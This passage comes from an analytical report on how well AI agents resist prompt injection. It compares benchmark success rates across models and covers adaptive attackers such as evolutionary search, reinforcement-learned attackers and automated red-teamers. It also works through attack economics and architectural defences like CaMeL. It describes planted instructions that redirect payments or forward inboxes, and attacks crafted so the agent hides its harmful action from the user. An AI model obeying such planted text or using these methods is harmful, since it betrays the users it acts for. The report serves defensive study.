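For GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%. Gray Swan reported 20.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three data points for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. They show the same gap, which becomes very large by the hundredth attempt.

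| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (first set) | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (first set) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The attempts aren't independent because many attacks succeed in some scenarios and almost none succeed in others. After the first success in a vulnerable scenario, further successes there don't add to the count, and attempts on the resistant scenarios mostly fail.

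A simple model reproduces the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that attacks can succeed in only 22% of scenarios, and that each attempt in those scenarios has a 14% chance of working. Then 3.1% of all attempts succeed on average, and 20% of scenarios have at least one successful attack within 15 attempts. After 100 attempts per scenario, this model predicts that 22% will have had at least one success, whereas the formula for independent attempts predicts 96%.

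When the two-group model is fitted to the Opus 4.5 rates for 1 and 10 attempts, it predicts 61% after 100 attempts, close to the 63% that Gray Swan found.

Measurements at 1 and 15 attempts can't establish that attacks on the hard scenarios would never succeed, although this pattern suggests that further attempts stop helping the attacker. Finding out what happens after 1,000 attempts requires making 1,000 attempts. Suppose that each attempt on a hard scenario works one time in a thousand. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates would barely change, to 3.2% on one attempt and 21% within 15. But after 1,000 attempts, attacks would have succeeded in about 71% of all scenarios instead of 22%.

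Clustering also means that few users face the average risk. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved computer use. Anthropic reports a success rate within 15 attempts of 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. For a company whose agent operates a screen, 4.1% is a better planning figure than the overall 1.0%, though its own task might be easier or harder to attack.

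Losses can cluster for the same reason. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every malicious email has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on any given agent, or that most emails never work and a few work on nearly every agent that reads them. Total losses over many years might be the same in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who finds an email that works can send it to everybody at once. An insurer would charge more for that risk or might decline to cover it.

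### OpenAI's scores, direct and indirect

OpenAI also publishes results from its own test, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red generates the attacks. OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection separately. It gives the share of attacks resisted, so the failure rates here are 100% minus that share.

Direct injection now almost never succeeds in these tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. OpenAI reported 0.01% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

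Indirect injection has been harder to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of attempts, and Astra reduced that to 0.21%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, matched it on direct attacks in OpenAI's October update but resisted only 97.13% of indirect ones. If OpenAI kept the test the same, GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate is about 14 times Astra's. A business buying a GPT-6 model therefore needs the results for that specific model.

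Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI's indirect failure rate fell by a factor of 18, while the rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell by a factor of about three. One explanation for the difference is that OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra as well as to test it. OpenAI had GPT-Red generate malicious text, trained Astra to resist it while still completing legitimate tasks, and then measured the result with attacks from GPT-Red. Training like this will usually improve a model's resistance to that attacker more than its resistance to others.

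Clustering could account for part of the difference too. In a soft scenario, an attacker with 15 attempts may still get through after training has made each attempt much less likely to work. The two measures would then fall at different speeds even if the model had not been trained towards the test. Either way, threefold is the safer estimate of how much harder Astra made it for an outsider with a handful of prepared attacks to succeed, and it is still a substantial gain from a single generation of models.

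OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests, one on connected applications and one on search and function calls, because its recent models had saturated them. Since both companies have discarded benchmarks that became too easy, published trends tend to be short declines that end when a benchmark stops being informative.

### Whether more capable models are more robust

If robustness came with general ability, developers could expect prompt injection to fade as models improve, even if nobody worked on it. In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea broadly by giving 19 models 40 long tasks, such as repairing a program or setting up a server. The agent worked on an isolated computer, typing one command at a time, and met planted instructions in places like file names, settings and the output of its own commands. The experiment covered 56 attack scenarios and produced 41,824 runs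 under attack.

Attack success per run, as judged by the language model, ranged from 3.2% for the most robust model to 41.9% for the least. Its correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering many academic subjects, was −0.28. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better on average, but the correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation. With 19 models, it could easily be chance.

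The number of steps a model took was a better predictor. Models that took more steps to do the tasks when there was no attack tended to fall for attacks more often, with a correlation of about 0.50. Seeing more planted text during longer runs can't fully explain this, because for any single model, longer tasks weren't riskier than shorter ones. Some other difference between the models must be involved, perhaps how readily they follow up whatever they come across.

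INFUSE is a limited guide to current products. Its newest models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, its smallest had 3 billion parameters, and its absolute rates apply to one simple program for running agents. Weak models can also look safe because they lack the skill to carry out an attack, which would make the results understate how much capability helps models resist attacks.

In the GPT-5.6 family, whether the most capable model is also the most robust depends on the test. Sol, the most capable of the three versions, did worst on OpenAI's own indirect prompt injection test, failing 3.77% of the time against 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic. But Sol did best on Gray Swan's first set, where attackers beat it within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, against 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Relying on either test alone could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion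 about whether capability helps.

Capability has also improved with little gain in robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol was barely harder to attack than GPT-5.5 (20.0% against 20.8% on the same set). Small models can become more robust, too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a gain in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. The evidence fits the view that robustness comes mostly from deliberate effort. Robustness looks tied to capability because the companies with the most capable models have also worked hardest on preventing prompt injection.

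### Differences between companies and the lag of other models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers newer models than INFUSE does. PromptArmor is a security company that works on the risks of buying AI products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that those products are vulnerable. It also advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models. Its absolute figures therefore deserve some suspicion. Its ranking of the models is less suspect, because the company has no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

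The benchmark uses professional tasks from an existing test called GDPval, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor plants attacks in them based on ones its researchers have discovered. The results are for five attempts.

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10.0% |
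| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 (DeepSeek) | 51.4% |
| Beam 1.0 (Reflection) | 72.9% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 91.4% |

Google leads on this benchmark, and Anthropic's models come behind OpenAI's best. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic was well ahead of both. Some of this difference may be noise, because the margins of error for Astra and Fable 5.2, about four percentage points each, overlap. Still, 10.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with five attempts on one benchmark, but only 4.8% succeeded with 15 attempts on the other. Different tasks and attacks expose different weaknesses, and no company has shown that it leads across all of them.

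The gap between the top and the middle of the table is much too large to be noise. The seven other Chinese models PromptArmor tested all did worse than Qwen3.8-Max, with attack success rates up to 51.4%. The best Chinese models were about as robust as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI replaced as its leading model in September 2026. By that measure they were less than a year behind, but an attacker with five attempts was around four times as likely to succeed against them as against Astra.

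Many models in the lower part of the table are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Their makers can't update copies that customers already run, so vulnerable versions may stay in use long after a better one comes out. A newer version can also be more vulnerable than the one before it. Attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 50.0% against its Kimi K3.1 Pro.

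Keeping the weights private doesn't make a model robust, as Grok 4.5's 91.4% shows. The figure for its successor, Grok 4.7, was 33.3%. Such a large drop within one product line suggests that a company starting from a bad position can improve a lot quickly, though the last few per cent may be harder to eliminate.

This spread matters as much for timing as the record low. Companies will build agents for high-stakes work on many different models, and some will choose a cheap one. If "solved" means that the best model passes, prompt injection will be solved months or years before a typical deployed agent passes.

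### What a falling curve supports

The trend most strongly supports a narrow conclusion, that attacks which worked on the leading models of early 2026 work much less often on their successors. This is useful because many real attackers copy what has worked before, and a model that resists old attacks forces them to find new ones. A single attack attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeds about one time in a thousand, the rate assumed in the earlier example of a malicious email at a company. Whether that rate is tolerable still depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

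The curve gives weaker support to the idea that models have learned to recognise attacks in general. If they had, newly written attacks should do no better than old ones, but success rates against both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose by a few percentage points when Gray Swan enlarged its set. A rise that small means most of the resistance carried over to the newer attacks. Such partial generalisation is probably what one should expect from training on a wide range of examples.

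Benchmarks can also miss a weakness because of where they place the attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 supports this with similar or better results on every injection test it includes, but adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Those circumstances probably involve pasted text, since Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists "pasted text in user messages" among the behaviour changes that developers may need to address.

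Benchmark scores can improve even as a new weakness of this sort appears. Anthropic's tests place malicious instructions in tool results, the material an agent fetches. When a user copies a stranger's email into the chat, any malicious instructions in it arrive inside the user's own message, which the model has good reason to obey. Training a model to distrust tool results could therefore improve every score without protecting it from attacks in pasted text.

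None of these results meets the standard for "solved on tests" set out earlier, which is that attackers who adapt over 100 attempts succeed in under 1% of scenarios. Fable 5.1's 1.0% comes close, but its attackers had only 15 attempts and couldn't change their approach. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In the same document, it reports that an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, even with the model's usual fallback to an older model in place.

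## Tests with attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker watches how the target responds and revises the attack. The attacker may be a person typing one version after another, or a program that uses a language model to write the attacks. Most published defences that looked strong on fixed tests have failed against adaptive attackers. The newest leading models resist them far better, although a patient attacker still succeeds on some tasks.

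### Twelve defences, before and after

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, ten of them against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Three change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three retrain the model on examples of attacks, and four add a classifier that screens text. The last two rely on a secret. One of these, MELON, runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably came from something it read, so MELON flags an attack.

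The researchers used four kinds of attacker and chose the ones they thought most likely to beat each defence. The first adjusted the attack using the model's internal calculations. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for successful attacks. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000.

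The table shows the share of 80 AgentDojo scenarios in which the evolutionary search found an attack that worked, with up to 800 tries at each. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
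| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns are the most instructive because the fixed attack never worked on that model. A tester who used only that attack would have given a perfect score to every defence, and also to the model with no defence.

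Retraining did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, succeeded 2% of the time on the fixed test and 96% of the time under the search. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when no attack was under way from 74% to 39%.

People were still better attackers than the program. On 29 scenarios that both attacked, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each. The comparison favors the people, since up to 500 of them were matched against a single run of the program. Among those who tried all 29, the best individual succeeded in 75%.

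The study tested models from 2025. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because their attacks could not have worked against those designs in most of the scenarios. The study is therefore strong evidence against defences that depend on a model recognising or ignoring an attack, but it provides little evidence about rules outside the model.

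### Why the order of moves matters

Let s(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. A fixed test measures s(a₀, d), where somebody wrote a₀ before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence and then choose the attack that works best against it:

max over a of s(a, d) ≥ s(a₀, d)

A fixed test therefore shows only the minimum an attacker can achieve. For PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack success rate was 0% on the fixed test but reached 71% with the search.

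An adaptive test also gives only a minimum for the attack success rate, though usually a higher one, because nobody can try every attack. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Google DeepMind's own testing. A general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to one family of techniques, it succeeded in 64%. The general attacker could also have used those techniques but hadn't exploited them fully.

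*The Attacker Moves Second* tested defences that did not change while people worked on breaking them. A company that hosts its own model can respond to an attack by retraining the model or adding a filter, and then the attacker has to start again. The outcome in practice therefore depends a lot on how quickly and cheaply each side can respond to the other.

### A public competition against thirteen models

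The Gray Swan competition behind the benchmark discussed earlier also relied on human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%.

Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. They could write text in only one place, such as the body of an email. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the agent also had to not mention the action in its final answer to the user.

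Attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate was highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was in between at 4.8%. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates are also lower because an attack counted only if the final answer hid it. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its final answer hid the attack only about 24% of the time, so by a rough calculation it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A final answer that reveals the attack helps if the user can still undo the damage, but it doesn't bring back money or private data.

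Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas when the contest ended. Participants could reword a successful attack and score with it again, so the rise doesn't show that they kept succeeding in new scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that beat strong models usually worked on weak ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed test built from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look immune.

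The reruns also show that one participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who finds an attack like that doesn't need to know which model a victim's agent uses.

### Anthropic's adaptive tests

Anthropic publishes more detailed results from tests with adaptive attackers than any other developer. For coding and computer use, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Shade makes 200 attempts at each scenario. For browser use, Anthropic built its own test with attacks from professional red-teamers, who get ten attempts per scenario.

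The next table comes from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, which reports results with and without extra safeguards. For coding and computer use, the safeguards are filters that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. Anthropic calls these filters probes. For browser use, the safeguard is Anthropic's auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions. All figures are for models that reason before answering.

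| Test | Model | Attempts that worked, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that worked, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
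| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Browser use | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser use | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser use | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
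| Browser use | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 is clearly harder to attack than Opus 4.8, but how much harder depends on how many times the attacker can try. In coding, the share of attempts that worked fell by a factor of more than 12, while the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts fell only from 23 to 13. Someone who sends one malicious file to many coding agents will therefore succeed much less often than before, but an attacker who can try 200 times on one target can still break more than half as many scenarios.

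In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successful attempts against Opus 5 came in one scenario, and all 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. That is very good news for a business whose agent does tasks like those 13, but a business can't easily tell in advance whether its own task is more like the one where attacks succeeded.

The launch-day result of 13 broken coding scenarios probably understates the problem, because Shade had tuned its attacks on earlier models before using them on Opus 5. Anthropic later reported that an attacker with the same number of attempts beat Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios. The most likely explanation is that this attacker was better matched to the model, although changes to the scenarios or the set-up may have contributed.

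Anthropic used to supplement these tests with a live bug bounty, in which people attacked its latest model directly. It was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it released the model.

Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 in the browser tests succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, about 32 times the rate for Sonnet 5, the less capable model. In the coding tests, the two models were almost equally robust. A model that resists injected text in a code repository may still obey it on a web page, so the coding results were a poor guide to choosing a model for a browser agent.

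### What zero successes in 129 scenarios can show

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The result looked promising enough that The Decoder titled its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The safeguards mostly explain this result, not Opus 5 itself. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 scenarios without auto mode and in none with it. Attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 scenarios without auto mode and in one with it. The relevant figure for a business that runs Opus 5 in its own software without equivalent filters is 11 broken scenarios out of 129.

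Zero successes also leave room for a real failure rate. Suppose that a fraction r of all browser tasks are breakable within ten attempts, and that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of those tasks. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at the usual level of confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. But if it were 2.3%, an attacker who tried 30 kinds of browser task would have about an even chance of finding a breakable one.

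The limit should be based on the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts, because successes cluster by scenario, as they did on the fixed tests. If the attempts were independent, the limit would fall to about 0.2% per attempt, but ten attempts at a scenario that can't be broken are little evidence about the next scenario. Without safeguards, the roughly 48 successful attempts on Opus 5 came from just 11 scenarios, where more than four in ten attempts succeeded.

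This report earlier defined "solved on tests" as attackers succeeding in under 1% of scenarios within 100 attempts. To show that with the same confidence, Anthropic would need to test about 299 representative scenarios, with ten times as many attempts at each, and have no attack succeed.

The scenarios aren't a random sample either. Anthropic chose them so that the agent always sees the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But the test may also be too easy, because Anthropic describes attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with the model but doesn't say that they practised against auto mode. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, attackers got past the classifiers once they could see how the classifiers responded. The browser results also don't include how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted.

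The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more demanding test of this kind under way, a three-week public bug bounty against agents as companies deploy them. Gray Swan is running it, and several developers are co-sponsoring it.

### Whether real attackers get this much help

The people who run these tests concede that the tests favour the attacker. Anthropic calls its assumptions "deliberately permissive", since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up, and each failed attempt raises the chance of detection. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about their participants, who could read the whole conversation, whereas a stranger who emails a company's agent typically gets no reply.

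*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited attacker, one that knows neither the user's request nor which defence is in place and learns only how often each version of its attack works. Criminals could often find that out, for example by planting text that redirects payments and counting the payments that arrive. In each of only six rounds, the attacker uses a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to review which versions have worked best, guess what kind of defence is in place and write a new version.

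That was enough to get past PIGuard, which blocked every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeed. The attacks succeeded most often when users delegated the most. They worked 17.3% of the time when the user named the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. In that case the planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction from an outsider, because the user has asked for instructions.

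GPT-4o-mini is an old, weak model, though. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6% of AutoDojo's attacks got past PIGuard. The objection about limited feedback is therefore stronger when the model itself is robust, because an attacker who sees almost no successes has little to learn from.

A criminal can also get feedback without touching the victim, by subscribing to a popular agent, practising on their own account as often as they like, and sending the finished attack to somebody else. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Such practice answers the objection that a real attacker has only one chance, but it doesn't reveal a company's private filters or the details of its files, and the developer may notice the account.

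So the permissive tests overstate how often an ordinary user's agent will fall for an attack. They better show what a well-funded attacker could do to a target worth preparing for, and agents trusted with high-stakes work are more likely to be such targets.

### Training against attackers that learn

If models fail because they trained on old attacks, an obvious remedy is to train them against an attacker that keeps learning. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, where researchers have studied similar attacks for longer, training made models meaningfully robust only when it kept generating new attacks. Even then, the models resisted only the kinds of attack used in training.

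Several groups now do this for prompt injection. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker first learns from successful attacks written by stronger models, because an untrained attacker would rarely succeed and so have little to learn from. The defender then faces both the current attacker and earlier versions of it, which should keep it from forgetting how to resist old attacks. The last stage uses attackers saved from training to find the remaining weaknesses and gives the defender checked examples of how to respond.

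*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes RETA, a training method that rewards the model for checking each proposed action against the user's request instead of looking for signs of an attack. The reasoning is that an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change what the user asked for. This approach makes most sense when the request is specific.

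Such training can also make a model more vulnerable if the attacker becomes repetitive. Damianakis and Psounis report that, in the RETA work, adding computer-generated attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. To avoid this, RETA rewards its attacker for using strategies it has rarely used before. OpenAI had a similar problem with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, which settled on a narrow set of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

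Damianakis and Psounis's own experiment is the best evidence that leading companies' training helps against attackers who adapt. They ran their attacker, AutoPI, alongside three other recent ones. AutoPI works through a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, then revises the injections that fail.

AgentDojo's fixed template worked in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, while the strongest adaptive attacker succeeded in 84.1%. The template worked in four of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model, and no adaptive attacker succeeded in more than six, even with more than 500 attempts per scenario.

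This is much better than any of the twelve defences did in 2025, but the programs that wrote the attacks ran on fairly small Qwen models, so a leading model might have found more attacks that worked. Six scenarios out of 97 is also 6.2%, still well above the 1% standard.

### The pace and price of adaptation

Nobody has published a consistent record of how long new agents last before someone breaks them, so any estimate rests on scattered cases. VentureBeat reports that researchers at PromptArmor found a way to steal users' files through Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, within days of its launch. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, successful searches typically needed 13 to 110 tries, which a program can make in hours. Entrants in the public competition beat all 13 models within three weeks. The number of broken coding scenarios for Opus 5 rose from 13 to 40 within a few months.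 A reasonable guess is that a first working attack on a new agent takes days or weeks, and that attacks covering most of its tasks take months.

Defenders have also sped up. Gray Swan's competition now runs regularly, with rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Developers who take part receive the attacks on their own models and can train against them.

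OpenAI has automated much of the work. The attacker it built for its browser agent, described earlier, was an early example. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company automated the search because existing methods couldn't keep up with the models, and that the attacker's successor, GPT-Red, is meant to find weaknesses before a model's wider release. GPT-Red can make far more attempts than any human team. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) says it sends an attack, reads the response and uses the result to drop or develop that line of attack.

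Outsiders can run the same automation cheaply. Damianakis and Psounis have released the code, and one full run of AutoPI against Qwen3.6-35B took about 96 GPU-hours and broke roughly 400 scenarios. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, each broken scenario cost about 50 cents.

Haiku 5.5 was more expensive to attack. AutoPI had to run the agent about 7,400 times for every scenario it broke, against about 750 times for Qwen3.6-35B. At an assumed five cents a run, that comes to $370 per broken scenario. What this buys the defender depends on the prize:

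an attack pays if victims reached × chance it works × gain per success > cost of finding it

Suppose the finished attack works half the time. If each success brings in $50, the criminal needs about 15 targets to cover the $370 search, which is realistic only if the same attack works on many people's agents. If a success brings in $1 million, one target is enough to justify the search, even if it cost a thousand times as much.

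Cheap AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers when the defender is a company that hosts a leading model and trains it continually. These companies can attack their model privately before release, with tools that outsiders don't have, and then protect every customer at once. The falls in attack success from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, are too large to dismiss as overfitting to old tests, even if the real gain is smaller than the developers' figures suggest.

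Against almost everyone else, attackers have the advantage. A business that runs an open-weight model, keeps an old version or relies on a bought-in filter has a defence that doesn't change, and an attacker may be able to break it for less than a dollar. Even the best-defended models have become expensive to attack only relative to the sums involved in petty fraud. That expense may be enough to protect an agent that issues small refunds, but it offers little protection to one that can make a million-dollar payment on its own.

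## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

Another way to protect an agent is to assume that attackers will sometimes deceive its model, and let ordinary software decide which actions the agent may take. The model can still propose a million-dollar payment to a stranger, but the software blocks the payment if a rule forbids it, however persuasive the stranger's text was.

Narisetty and colleagues connect this idea to the "reference monitor", which J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Such a monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. A few lines of code that compare a payee with a list can meet these conditions, but a language model with billions of parameters can't.

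The main designs differ in how much information the software uses to decide whether to allow an action. The simplest check only which tool the model is trying to use and with what settings, while the most elaborate also track where every piece of data came from.

### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known of the elaborate designs. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he wanted, and says that Bob's address and the document's title are in the meeting notes, which a stranger may have been able to edit.

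An ordinary agent's model would read the notes and then decide what to do. In CaMeL, a model that sees only the user's request first writes a program for the whole task. In simplified form:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = extract("title of the document Bob wanted", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
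```

The "extract" lines call a second model, which reads the notes but has no tools, so it can only return a value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that an interpreter (ordinary software that runs the program) stores this value in a variable and makes the tool calls. The first model never reads the notes, so nothing in them can change the program.

Every value also carries labels that record its sources and who may read it. Before any tool runs, the interpreter gives the proposed call and its labels to a policy, which is ordinary code that returns "allow" or "deny". A sensible email policy would allow an attachment to go only to people who may already read it.

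If the stranger adds an instruction to the notes for the agent to forward the user's inbox, the second model may well try to follow it. But that model has no mail tool, and the program has no line that forwards mail, so the inbox isn't forwarded.

A subtler attacker replaces Bob's address with their own. The program runs as written and tries to send the document to the attacker. The labels stop this attack because the new address isn't among the document's permitted readers. Garby and colleagues work through a similar case in their formal language, where an address extracted from an email keeps its "untrusted" label all the way to the mail tool.

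But the attacker could also leave the address alone and change the title, so that the agent sends Bob last year's price list instead of the current one. If Bob may read both, the policy allows it. CaMeL doesn't prevent this attack because its rules control where data goes but don't check whether the data is correct.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program or send data where the policy forbids it. This guarantee assumes that the user's request contains no planted text, that the initial labels are right and that the policy forbids what it should. The original version also had the side channels described earlier, which could leak small amounts of private information.

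Teams of agents make the first assumption harder to meet. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how text planted in a database can pass from one agent to another. If the second agent treats the first one's message as a trusted request, its planning model reads the planted text.

Narisetty and colleagues report that in the original tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it covers succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL ran much more slowly than defences that only add a filter or change the prompt.

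### Simpler versions of the idea

CaMeL builds on the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. In this pattern, the model that calls tools never receives untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, processes that text, and the first model refers to its results only by name. For example, the first model can tell the software to send the contents of "VAR1" to the user's manager without receiving those contents itself. The drawback is that it can't change its plans based on what VAR1 contains.

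*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern and five others. CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
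| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Change the value behind a name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program before reading anything | Change the values that the program passes along |
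| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

The action selector gives the strongest protection but produces the least useful agent. It suits a customer-service bot that can only send a link to the last order or point to the password settings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list only the dual-model pattern for a software-engineering agent, the most open-ended of their ten case studies. They think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they advise developers to build agents for narrower jobs.

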